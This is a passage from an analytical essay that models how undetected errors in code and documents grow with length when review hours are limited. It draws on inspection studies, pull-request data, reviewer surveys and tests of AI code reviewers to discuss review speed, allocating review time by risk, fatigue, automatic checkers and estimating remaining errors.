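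On the exponential curve, the product keeps rising towards v0 as reading speed increases, so reading faster always finds slightly more errors, up to a limit of 13.9 in the running example.

On McCann's straight line, the product peaks at 667 lines an hour and the cap is 33 errors. A team with more than 3,333 lines should therefore read 3,333 of them and leave the rest unread.

McCann also calculates this speed, as 664.5 lines an hour, but he recommends 91 on the assumption that teams can add hours. With only five hours, a team reading 91 lines an hour would cover 456 lines and find 8.5 errors, about a quarter of what it could find in the same time in a long artifact at 667 lines an hour.

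### When to leave lines unread

Whether to skim or skip depends on how the chance of catching an error grows with the seconds spent on a line.

If each extra second on a line adds less than the one before, reviewers should spend equal time on lines of equal risk. Suppose reviewers of the 1,000-line artifact spend 27 seconds on each line in one half and 9 seconds on each line in the other. On the exponential curve they miss 35% of the errors in the slow half and 71% in the fast half, which leaves 10.6 errors, compared with 10 if they spend 18 seconds on every line. Equal time is also best on the curves with a detection ceiling or a mixture of easy and hard errors.

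If reviewers need some time on a line before they can see anything wrong with it, spreading their time too thinly wastes it. In McCann's straight-line model, reviewers find nothing in the first 2.7 seconds on a line, and scarce time is best used at 5.4 seconds a line. The effect is stronger on the rising-rate Weibull curve that Lijo tested. If reviewers catch half the errors at 200 lines an hour, v·p(v) peaks at 149 lines an hour. At that rate, they cover 743 lines in five hours and find at most 10.6 errors.

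The table gives the errors found in five hours by reading all, half or a quarter of a 4,000-line artifact.

| Detection curve | All 4,000 lines | 2,000 lines | 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12.7 | 11.7 | 10 |
| Easy and hard errors mixed | 16.0 | 13.3 | 10 |
| McCann's slope | 32 | 28 | 17 |
| Rising rate (Weibull, shape 2) | 3.4 | 6.4 | 10 |

A team that doesn't know its curve could reasonably read half the artifact. That falls at most 17% short of the best result in the table on the first three curves, and 36% short on the rising-rate curve. Reading everything is best on the first three curves but misses two thirds of the errors on the rising-rate curve.

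The best data on speed favor covering more lines, at least up to a point. Paulk's slopes imply that programmers reviewing their own code at 400 lines an hour still catch 40% to 45% of the defects. In five hours at that speed, they would find 16 to 18 errors in 2,000 lines, compared with 10 in 1,000 lines at half the speed. But programmers already understand code they have just written, so they may need less time to get started than other readers. Paulk's straight-line fit also can't hold for very fast reading, so it doesn't justify going on to 1,000 lines an hour.

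A team that carefully reads part of an artifact knows which lines nobody has checked, and can test them harder or hold them back. After a skim of the whole artifact, every line is recorded as reviewed. The error count doesn't include this advantage of partial reading.

### Lines that differ in risk

Splitting review time evenly across lines makes sense only if the lines are equally risky. Suppose half of the 1,000 lines have 0.03 errors per line and the other half have 0.01. The total is still 20 errors, and an even split of the five hours still leaves 10 undetected.

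Koopman solved the general problem for searches at sea. As Lijo summarizes his rule, searchers put effort only where the target is likely enough, and they leave every place they search with the same chance of a miss. For the reviewers, it works like this:

- At the start, a minute in the riskier half finds three times as many errors as a minute in the safer half, so all the time goes to the riskier half.
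- After 3.96 hours, the riskier half is down from 15 undetected errors to 5, the same as the safer half.
- From then on a minute is worth the same in either half, so reviewers divide the remaining 1.04 hours equally.

The riskier half gets 4.48 hours of review, at 112 lines an hour, and the safer half gets 0.52 hours, at about 960 lines an hour. Each half is left with 4.33 undetected errors, so U is 8.7.

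How reviewers split their hours matters little if they correctly identify the riskier half. Dividing the hours three to one, in proportion to expected errors, leaves 8.8 errors undetected, the same number as ignoring the safer half.

As the artifact grows, it takes longer to reduce the errors remaining per line in the riskier half to the level in the safer half. Past about 1,260 lines, the riskier half should get all five hours. At 2,000 lines, reading only that half leaves 25 errors, compared with 28.3 for an even split. The cap on errors found also rises, from 13.9 to 20.8, because it now depends on the error density of the riskier half.

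Lijo applies the rule to a worker who can keep checking AI drafts for as long as checking saves more time than it takes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and letting it through wastes 600, drafts are worth checking only when more than 0.85% of them are wrong. A team with a fixed budget instead stops at a level set by its available hours, which is 0.0087 undetected errors per line in the 1,000-line example.

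The rule depends on how well the reviewers can judge where the errors are. If they mix up the two halves and spend 4.48 hours on the safer one, they leave 14.4 errors. To do better than an even split on average with this plan, they have to pick the right half at least 77% of the time. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the true chance of success from the chance that searchers calculate using their own beliefs. It proves that the true chance under the best plan approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, but a team with only five hours can't rely on that result.

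Difficulty is a weaker reason than risk to divide review time unevenly. Suppose the halves have equal error density, but at 200 lines an hour reviewers catch 75% of the errors in one and 29% in the other. On the exponential curve, reviewers find the most errors, 10.5, by spending three hours on the easier half and two on the harder one. They find 10.4 with an even split, and 10.1 if they slow down for difficult code and spend two hours on the easier half and three on the harder one, so slowing down makes little difference. If difficult code also has more errors, reviewers who slow down for it may well find more than they would with an even split.

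### Where reviewers' attention goes

Code review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a seeded error, and the researchers randomly assigned which error came first. They didn't tell participants about the errors.

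One error was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. Of the 56 people who saw its file first, 34 found the error (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw the file last (36%). The other error was a missing "break" statement that made a program charge the wrong shipping cost. Of the 50 people who saw its file first, 26 found the error (52%), compared with 24 of the 56 who saw the file last (43%), a difference that could easily be chance.

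The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, or 29% less. The exponential curve predicts that this difference would lower detection of the shipping error from 52% to 41%, close to the 43% observed. So position may have affected detection of both errors, and the experiment may have been too small to show it for the shipping error. For the discount error, the curve predicts a fall from 61% to 48%, but the actual fall was about twice as large. Chance, tiredness or a loss of attention that screen time doesn't capture could explain the rest. A file can also be on screen while the reviewer looks at another one.

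Uneven attention does little harm by itself. If reviewers of the 1,000-line artifact divided their five hours between the two halves in the ratio of 8.6 to 6.1, they would leave 10.07 errors instead of 10. It does more harm when the riskier lines come last. With the 0.03 and 0.01 densities, the same uneven reading leaves 9.5 errors if the riskier half comes first and 10.7 if it comes last. Alphabetical order has no connection with risk, so a team could catch more errors in the same review time by putting the riskiest files at the top. Most participants didn't notice the effect of position, and 73% said it had no influence on whether they found the discount error.

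Outside the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues found the same pattern in comments on 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes) from 138 open-source projects. Later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) also examined change size in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten would roughly halve the odds. This fits a limited budget being spread over more text, although a file may also receive no comment because a reviewer read it carefully and found nothing.

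Their results on bugs fit the model less well. If review gets worse as changes get longer, files in the smallest changes should have the fewest later bugs. But more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files later had a bug, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and more than 59% in changes of over 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context to judge them.

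That is possible, but their measure of bugs is rough. They counted a file as having a later bug if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error" in its message. The fix may have repaired something much older than the review. Small changes may also be common in files that developers are always fixing, whoever reviews them. By this measure 57% of files had a later bug, which seems too high for a count of errors that reviewers missed. The rate also rose only slightly with position, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth.

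Rahman and colleagues also cite the earlier experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. But the experiment found that the odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when it came last, and this figure doesn't apply to the shipping error.

Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the listed alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes. Starting there is a crude version of Koopman's rule, and it works if the largest changes have the most errors per line, not just the most errors in total.

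### One reviewer or two

Suppose two people split the five hours, and each reads all 1,000 lines in two and a half hours. At that speed, 400 lines an hour, each misses 71% of the errors on the exponential curve. If they miss errors independently, both miss 0.71 × 0.71, or 50%, the same share one person would miss at 200 lines an hour. If they divide the text instead, each reads 500 lines at 200 lines an hour and they again miss 50%, so on this curve only the total hours matter.

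Sharing doesn't help with a mixture of easy and hard errors either. Each reader misses 67% of the errors, and 50% are again missed by both. Multiplying the two rates gives 44%, which is too low because the errors that one reader misses are mostly hard ones, which the other is likely to miss too.

Two readers do better than one if each has a separate ceiling, meaning that each is blind to a different 30% of the errors. Someone who has never worked with time zones may overlook a mistake that is obvious to a colleague. The gain is largest when time is plentiful:

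| Lines | Undetected errors, one reviewer for 5 hours | Undetected errors, two reviewers for 2.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

A second reader helps only if both people read the same lines. In long artifacts, most misses come from lack of time, so a second reader hardly helps. If reviewers need time to get started, two quick readings are worse than one slow one. On the rising-rate curve, two people who each read all 1,000 lines leave 14.1 errors, while one reader, or two who divide the text, leave 10.

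Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested team size on a real project at Lucent, where developers wrote a compiler with more than 55,000 new lines of code over 18 months. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would review the code and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11.

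Their comparison of one team with two is the closest test of sharing a fixed budget, because the hours spent depended on the total number of reviewers, not on how they were grouped. One team of four found no more defects than two separate teams of two, and one team of two found no more than two people working separately. This agrees with the exponential curve, on which the grouping doesn't matter.

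Adding reviewers also added hours, so the comparison of team sizes does not hold the review budget fixed. Two reviewers found more defects than one, as expected, but four found no more than two did. On the exponential curve, if two people catch half the defects, four should catch three quarters. Porter and colleagues found that individual reviewers did as well in larger teams as in smaller ones and rarely reported the same defects, which makes the result harder to explain. They suspect that larger teams dismissed some real defects in their meetings, since those teams rejected more of the issues that reviewers had raised.

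The experiment may also have been too small. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four and 26 used a single team of two, and the number of defects found in a unit of code ranged from none to about 20. A simulation had suggested that five inspections of each kind would be enough to reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in detection, but that estimate depended heavily on how much the units varied.

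Reviewers also spent much of their time on things other than defects. Only 13% of the issues they raised while reading individually turned out to be defects that affected how the program worked or whether it met its requirements. Another 35% to 40% were about style and maintenance. Five hours of looking for errors may therefore take more than five hours of review.

*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* is a follow-up in which Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) looked for what did explain the number of defects found. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether each of two particular reviewers was on the team together accounted for about half of the variation. Team size and the number of teams added nothing significant.

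The logarithm of code size explained more than size itself, but this doesn't settle whether finds level off in longer code, as they do under a fixed budget. Poisson models like theirs usually predict the logarithm of the expected count, and in such a model the logarithm of size also fits best when finds grow in proportion to size.

Differences in defects found between parts of the compiler are useful for dividing up review hours. Porter and colleagues could not separate the effect of the part from the effects of the author and the project stage, because particular developers wrote particular parts at particular times. A manager deciding where to spend review time doesn't need to separate them, since records of any of the three could help identify riskier code. The records would cover only the defects reviewers found, though, and a part with few may have been hard to check.

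A comparison of two reviewers suggests that who gets the hours matters more than how many people share them. Suppose detection follows the exponential curve and one reviewer finds errors twice as fast as the other. If they split the five hours equally on the 1,000-line artifact, they leave 7.1 errors. If one reviewer works all five hours alone, the faster one leaves 5 and the slower one leaves 10.

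## When reviewer hours or automatic checks grow with length

The running example gives reviewers five hours whether the artifact has 500 lines or 8,000. Most teams would find some extra time for the longer one. To see how much that helps, suppose review hours follow a power of length:

H(L) = H₁ (L/1,000)^β

Here H₁ is the budget at 1,000 lines, and β (beta) is the percentage by which hours rise when length rises by 1%. Review speed is L/H, so a 1% rise in length now raises speed by (1 − β)% instead of 1%. The miss rate rises by s(v) times that amount, and the growth exponent becomes

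1 + (1 − β)s(v)

When β is 0, the budget is fixed. When β is 1, reviewers read at the same speed at every length, so undetected errors grow linearly whatever the detection curve. If error density also changes with length, its exponent α adds to the growth exponent, as before. With α = 0.3, undetected errors would grow as length to the power 1.3 even if reviewer hours grew in proportion to length.

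Adding too few review hours reduces undetected errors only modestly. With β = 0.5, a team reviewing 8,000 lines spends 14 hours instead of 5, and undetected errors fall from 147 to 125.

### Hours needed to hold errors down

A team might aim for a constant rate of undetected errors, such as one per 100 lines, or a constant number in the whole artifact. The table gives the reviewer hours each aim requires, starting from the basic case.

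| Lines | Hours for 1 undetected error per 100 lines | Undetected errors | Hours for 10 undetected errors in all | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| 8,000 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 50 |

Reviewers can keep the rate of undetected errors constant by reading at 200 lines an hour, but to keep the number constant they must slow down as the artifact grows. The 2,000-line artifact has 40 errors, so leaving 10 means missing a quarter of them. On the exponential curve, that takes 36 seconds per line, or 20 hours. In general, reviewing L lines takes (L/200) × log₂(L/500) hours.

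These figures are optimistic, because the curve assumes that reviewers find almost every error given enough time. If some errors are harder to find than others, holding U at 10 takes 30 hours at 2,000 lines, 140 at 4,000 and 600 at 8,000. If reviewers can never catch more than 70% of errors, no amount of time is enough beyond about 1,670 lines, because more than 10 errors are undetectable. A team that promises the same number of errors in a report ten times as long may therefore be unable to achieve that through review.

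### The speed a reviewer would choose

Nobody has to pick either aim in advance. Suppose an hour of review costs w and a missed error costs c. The total cost is

wH + cδL(1 − p(L/H))

Let t = H/L be the hours spent per line. The cost is then L[wt + cδ(1 − p(1/t))]. Because L multiplies the whole expression, the same t minimizes the cost at every length. A reviewer who weighs each hour against the errors it would catch therefore reads long and short artifacts at the same speed, and β is 1. McCann's rate of 91 lines an hour is also the same at every length. With constant costs and density, superlinear growth in undetected errors comes only from the cap on hours.

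In the basic case, reviewers who have spent five hours on 1,000 lines are still finding about 1.4 errors an hour. Stopping there makes sense if a missed error adds about 43 minutes of later work. If it adds ten hours, they should spend 24 hours on 1,000 lines, leaving 0.7 errors, or 192 hours on 8,000 lines, leaving 5.8. A five-hour cap is far below both, and it does more harm on the longer artifact, where one more hour of review would find about 2.5 errors and save about 25 hours of later work.

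Lijo derives the corresponding result for someone checking an AI draft that contains at most one important error. The draft is wrong with probability q, and finding an error takes κ hours on average. An error costs R hours to repair if the checker finds it and c hours if not. The best checking time is

κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q† is the error rate above which drafts are worth checking, 0.85% in the earlier example. Above that rate, the chance that an error escapes stays at q†, however often the AI is wrong. Lijo doesn't vary the length of the draft, but the formula gives the same answer as the calculation above. Doubling the length doubles κ and, if errors are rare, roughly doubles q. The ratio q/q† stays the same, so both the checking time and the escape rate double.

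His result has the odd implication that when authors make fewer errors, reviewers spend less time but miss just as many. In the example where each missed error means ten lost hours, halving the error density from 0.02 to 0.01 saves reviewers five of their 24 hours on 1,000 lines, but they still miss 0.7 errors. With a fixed budget, the same improvement would halve the number of undetected errors and save no time.

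Underestimating the error density is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Reviewers who think this artifact has a tenth of its actual errors spend about 7 hours on it and leave 7.2 errors, which is 48 hours worse than the best plan. Reviewers who think it has ten times its actual errors spend 41 hours and do only about 10 hours worse than the best plan. Lijo finds the same asymmetry and recommends erring on the side of distrust.

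### Review in a crowded queue

The calculation assumes that an hour of review costs the same no matter how busy the reviewers are. When other work is waiting, an hour spent on one artifact also delays that work.

Bartolucci and Vivo model that delay as a queue in which tasks reach one team at random times and wait their turn. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. If the time per task stays the same, raising ρ from 50% to 90% makes the average wait nine times as long. The model assigns a penalty θ to each hour of reviewer time to reflect this delay, so θ rises steeply as the team gets busier.

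A reviewer then checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the loss from an undetected error and κ is the rate at which review removes risk (the inverse of Lijo's κ). The reviewer works on such a draft until its remaining risk falls to that threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with two streams of drafts that arrive at the same rate, one with a larger share of risky drafts. In the safer stream, θ is 0.43 and the threshold is 11%, compared with 1.32 and 33% in the riskier one.

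By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error gets about 46 minutes of checking in the safer stream and 13 minutes in the riskier one. The chance that an error gets through therefore rises from 11% to 33% for the same draft. The parameters are illustrative, not estimates, but the logic doesn't depend on careless reviewers, since people who check less under pressure may be making the best use of their time.

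On the exponential curve, undetected errors per line under the cheapest plan are proportional to the price of a reviewer hour. If a longer artifact crowds the review queue and so raises that price, undetected errors grow faster than length, even without a fixed cap on hours.

Undetected errors can also reduce the time available for later reviews, because the same people often have to fix them. Suppose a team has five hours a week for review and repairs, 1,000 new lines arrive each week, and every undetected error comes back the following week and takes 12 minutes to fix. On the running example's curve, the team ends up with about 15 undetected errors a week instead of 10, and spends about three hours on repairs and less than two on review. If 2,000 lines arrive each week, repairs soon need more than five hours, so the team stops reviewing and still falls behind on repairs.

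Naito points out that hiring tends to add a steady number of hours each year, while work may grow by a steady percentage. If work grows 30% a year and capacity grows by 10% of its original level each year, β starts at about 0.4 and falls to about 0.2 after ten years. The growth exponent at any given speed therefore moves back towards its fixed-budget value. Doubling capacity at the start, with no later growth, would delay the point where work exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years.

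### Tired reviewers

Added hours are also less effective if the same people work them. Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day allows each person four good hours, so the 40 hours needed to keep review speed constant on 8,000 lines would take one reviewer ten working days.

Suppose the reviewer instead works the 40 hours as five eight-hour days, and each hour after the fourth in a day is worth half an hour of fresh reading. The 40 hours are then worth 30, and the reviewer leaves 95 errors instead of 80. Getting back to 80 would take about 53 hours. If useful hours grow only as hours worked to the power γ (gamma), the growth exponent is 1 + (1 − βγ)s(v). With γ = 0.8 and hours worked growing in proportion to length, the exponent is 1.14 at 1,000 lines instead of 1.

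Splitting the work among more people avoids most of this loss, but each of them has to learn enough about the artifact to notice its errors.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents agreed that code review drained them more than before AI-assisted writing, while 24% disagreed. 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. Naito allows for fatigue by letting a reviewer's effective capacity fall below its maximum. Neither study measured how many more errors tired reviewers miss, so the penalty of one half in the example is a guess.

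### What happens to hours in practice

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. They had roughly doubled it by April 2026. Lines changed across the company grew about 3.5-fold, judging by the average per developer, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

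If each reviewer spent as much time on reviews as before, β was about 0.3. The growth exponent would then be about 1.2 with the speed sensitivity from Paulk's data and 1.5 with the running example's. But He and colleagues did not measure reviewer hours. Keeping hours in proportion to lines would have meant more than doubling each person's review time. In Newman and colleagues' survey at another company, the median respondent already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

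Reviewers seem to have handled the extra pull requests by reading carefully until they ran out of time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with such a comment therefore grew about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number without one grew about fourfold. Reviewers probably read some of the uncommented pull requests carefully and had nothing to say. But the share of all pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

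He and colleagues looked for the consequences in later fixes. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new-feature pull request, which suggests that authors were busier, not that their code was worse. The researchers estimated the excess of fixes over features at 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was similar after two weeks.

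This is weak evidence about review. The study compares AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and the same overloaded reviewers handled both. If those reviewers missed more errors in all pull requests, the comparison would not show it. The data also don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and 45.5% of pull requests were followed by a fix from the same author within a week anyway.

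Changes over time are more relevant, but fixes and reverts give conflicting estimates. At April 2026 levels of AI use, lines changed per developer had grown about 2.2-fold, bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) 1.4-fold. If each fix or revert corrected an error that review had missed, fixes would imply a growth exponent of 1.2 and reverts one of 0.4. However, fixes may repair old errors, and AI tools write pull request titles that are easier to classify as fixes. Developers may also prefer to patch a mistake rather than undo the whole change.

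A moderate loss of review quality would be hard to detect in such records. If these reviewers had started at 200 lines an hour on the running example's curve, they would have ended at about 470 lines an hour, and undetected errors per line would have risen by about half. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data support no stronger conclusion.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers about their reviewing. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted writing, 42% more often felt pressure to review faster and 13% felt it less often. The survey also found that 47% more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said less often. Of those asked about their strategies, 34% had set aside more time for review, but Newman and colleagues don't report how much more. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

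Figures from Faros AI, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, seem to show reviewer hours rising much faster. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites a 98% increase in merged pull requests and a 91% increase in review time across more than 10,000 developers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, describe the 91% as the increase in review time per pull request.

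Faros AI's review time is elapsed time, including waiting, as in the Chromium OS study, so the 91% rise does not measure reviewer effort. If it did, total review hours would have risen almost fourfold while the number of pull requests doubled, and β would be close to 2. When reviewers are overloaded, the queue gets longer even if they spend fewer minutes on each change. The 91% is therefore good evidence of crowding, if the vendor's data are sound, but effort per line could have risen or fallen.

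Cycle times at the company that He and colleagues studied show that elapsed time can be misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell because more changes were skipping substantive human review, not because reviewers had become faster. Among changes that still received such review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

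Changes in review hours are cleaner to study at patent offices, because examiners don't choose their own hours. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the time they were allowed per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the average patent they granted was less likely to be valid. The patents' validity gives some indication of what the examiners missed.

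### Automatic checkers

A program that checks code can spend the same effort on every line, however many lines there are. Suppose it catches a share a of the errors before people start reading, and people catch the same share of what remains as they would have without it. Then

U = δL(1 − a)(1 − p(L/H))

Taking logarithms turns the factor 1 − a into an added constant, as it does with density, so the growth exponent doesn't change. A checker that catches 55% of errors cuts the running example's undetected errors from 10 to 4.5 at 1,000 lines and from 147 to 66 at 8,000.

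Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes the same effect for the share of work that gets checked at all. Machines check a share m, and people with limited capacity check what they can of the rest. In his example, m is 20% and people can cover half of what remains, so 60% of the work gets checked. If the volume doubles, the checked share falls to 40%, and the amount of unchecked work triples, from 0.4 to 1.2 times the original volume. It would also triple without machines, from 0.5 to 1.5, if people could cover half of the original work. Gan notes that if machines could check everything, extra volume would do no harm.

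Checkers also take reviewer time, because people have to dismiss false alarms. Suppose a checker raises ten false alarms per thousand lines, and each takes three minutes to dismiss. That takes 1.8 seconds per line away from reading, which raises the human miss rate on the exponential curve by about 7% at every length. The exponent again stays the same, until the alarms use up all five hours at 10,000 lines. A checker with this many false alarms would be worth using if it caught more than about 7% of errors.

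AI reviewers catch far more than that, but they also miss a lot. Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. AI agents had written the changes to resolve real bug reports, and all of them had passed a benchmark's tests. After stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests but could not search the web.

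| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, though with diminishing returns for the largest model. Opus accepted one more wrong change at medium effort than at high effort, but cost 20% less. Across all three models at low, medium and high effort, reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong changes (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, so running one on every change is cheap.

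These miss rates may be higher than in ordinary work. Every wrong change had already passed one set of tests, so the easy errors were gone. The stricter tests may also have demanded too much, since 32 of the 55 wrong changes may have failed on something the bug report didn't ask for. Without those 32, the benefit of higher effort was no longer clear. The rates are also per change, and one change can contain several errors.

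A constant catch rate is an assumption, and it may fail when an AI reviewer reads a long document in one pass. Wan and Chen's AI judge seems to have missed a larger share of the errors in long stories. If the checker's miss rate rises by 0.2% for each 1% of length, the growth exponent rises by 0.2. Splitting the artifact into pieces of equal size would keep the rate steady for errors within a piece, but the checker could then overlook contradictions between pieces.

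AI review doesn't seem to have given reviewers much relief. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents had used AI for review, and that those who had were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of work. The most likely reason is that people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. The survey can't show how they would have managed without it.

### When people and machines miss the same errors

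The calculation so far assumes that reviewers catch the same share of the errors a checker missed as of any other errors. As with two human readers, this is too optimistic if the checker and the reviewers tend to catch the same errors. At 1,000 lines, a checker that misses 45% of errors and reviewers who miss 50% together miss 22.5% if their misses are unrelated. If the reviewers catch only errors that the checker also catches, the two together miss 45%, and the checker lowers U from 10 to 9 rather than 4.5.

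Partial overlap is more plausible. The next table assumes five reviewer hours and uses the curve on which errors vary in difficulty for human readers. In the last column, the checker catches the 55% of errors that people find easiest.

| Lines | Undetected errors, reviewers alone | With checker, unrelated misses | With checker, easiest errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
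| 2,000 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| 4,000 | 64.0 | 28.8 | 33.7 |
| 8,000 | 142 | 64 | 70 |

At 500 lines, the checker removes only about a sixth of the undetected errors, because careful reviewers would have found most of the easy errors anyway. At 8,000 lines, it removes half, because reviewers are reading too fast to catch even easy errors. A checker that finds the same kinds of errors as reviewers is therefore most useful when reviewers are too rushed to find them.

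Overlap also lowers the growth exponent, from 1.5 to about 1.24 at 1,000 lines. The errors left for people are mostly hard ones, which they often miss at any speed, so reading faster makes less difference. Still, at every length in the table, more errors go undetected than if the misses were unrelated.

Shen and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison, so their results cannot show how much human and AI misses overlap. A team could measure this by planting 100 errors in an artifact and having people and the AI reviewer check it separately. If people missed 50 and the AI missed 45, unrelated misses would leave about 22 errors that both missed, and complete overlap would leave 45. Separate checks matter because people who have read an AI's review may stop looking where it found nothing.

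## Which parameters the evidence constrains

A review record gives the number of errors found, which is the number in the artifact (δL) times the share that reviewers caught (p). It does not determine either factor separately. Suppose a team finds 10 errors in 1,000 lines. If it caught half of 20 errors, 10 remain. If it caught a fifth of 50, 40 remain, and if it caught about nine tenths of 11, one remains. The record is the same in all three cases, so a low count may mean that the artifact had few errors or that reviewers missed many.

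Some organizations compare the number of defects an inspection finds with their historical average, taking a high count as a sign of a poor document and a low count as a sign of a poor inspection. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that this is reliable only if defect density is roughly constant from one document to the next. Setting a minimum and maximum count per page may also lead inspectors to stop once they have found a passing number.

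Reading at several speeds solves only part of the problem. If detection follows the exponential curve, the errors found per line at two speeds are enough to calculate both δ and v0. With a detection ceiling c, the errors found per line are

δc(1 − exp(−v0/v))

and δ and c appear only as a product. Work with 20 errors per thousand lines and a 70% ceiling gives the same counts at every speed as work with 14 errors per thousand lines and no ceiling. The other six errors per thousand lines never enter any review record, so finding out about them takes information from outside the review.

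### Seeded errors

Planting errors in an artifact shows directly what share of them reviewers catch. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted errors and 10 real ones, the natural estimate is that the artifact had 20 real errors and 10 are left.

The estimate assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that seeded errors are much easier to find. Suppose reviewers found 10 of 20 real errors. If they caught 80% of the seeded errors, the estimate would be 12.5 real errors, with 2.5 left instead of 10. Seeded errors can also be harder to find than real ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the seeded errors, the estimate would be 25 real errors, with 15 left.

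One remedy is to put back errors that people really made. The experiments that supplied Briand and colleagues' data did this with requirements documents. Two of the documents contained errors their writers had made while writing them, and two others, from NASA, contained errors that developers had discovered in later phases of the project. These seeded errors are realistic, but they include only errors that someone found, so the hardest to find are still missing.

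Errors designed to be hard to detect may not be. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested an AI model that judged whether code review comments were true. The model rejected all 206 false comments that Kwon had written at three intended levels of difficulty. This showed that it could detect fakes of that kind, but not how it would do on subtler ones. Kwon then made 12 true comments false by altering them slightly, and the model rejected those too, but 12 rejections out of 12 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 25%.

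The main part of Kwon's study compared AI reviewer setups on eight source files with planted defects. Each setup reviewed every file three times, for 24 reviews per setup. The setup with two passes per file found the planted defect in 22 reviews, and the one with a single pass found it in 14. A standard test that treats each setup's 24 reviews as independent gives p = 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant.

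Three reviews of the same file by the same system are closer to one observation than to three. The two-pass setup did better than the other setup on five of the eight files and equally well on the remaining three. If the second pass made no difference, each of those five files would be equally likely to favor either setup, and all five would favor the same setup one time in 16, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. The p-value for another comparison, of 18 defects found against 9 by an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Seven of the outside tool's 24 runs had also returned nothing.

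Kwon could not distinguish the setups from the study's results, but did not conclude that they were equally good. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and setup, either all three reviews found the defect or none did. Three setups that started from identical stored instructions found 14, 15 and 20 defects on their first pass, a bigger spread than the two or three defects that the second pass added. Kwon estimated that the study needed 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more repeats would not have helped.

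Whether a reviewer catches one error in a document may be correlated with whether they catch the others, because a reviewer who misunderstands the document will probably miss several. If this correlation is ρ (rho), m errors carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 seeded errors in a single document carry about as much information as four independent errors.

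### Two reviewers and Pólya's estimate

Two people who read the same text independently can estimate the number of errors without planting any. In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya considered two proofreaders who find a and b errors, with c errors in common. If there are N errors and the proofreaders catch shares p and q of them, then a is about pN, b is about qN and, if they work independently, c is about pqN. Therefore

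N ≈ ab/c

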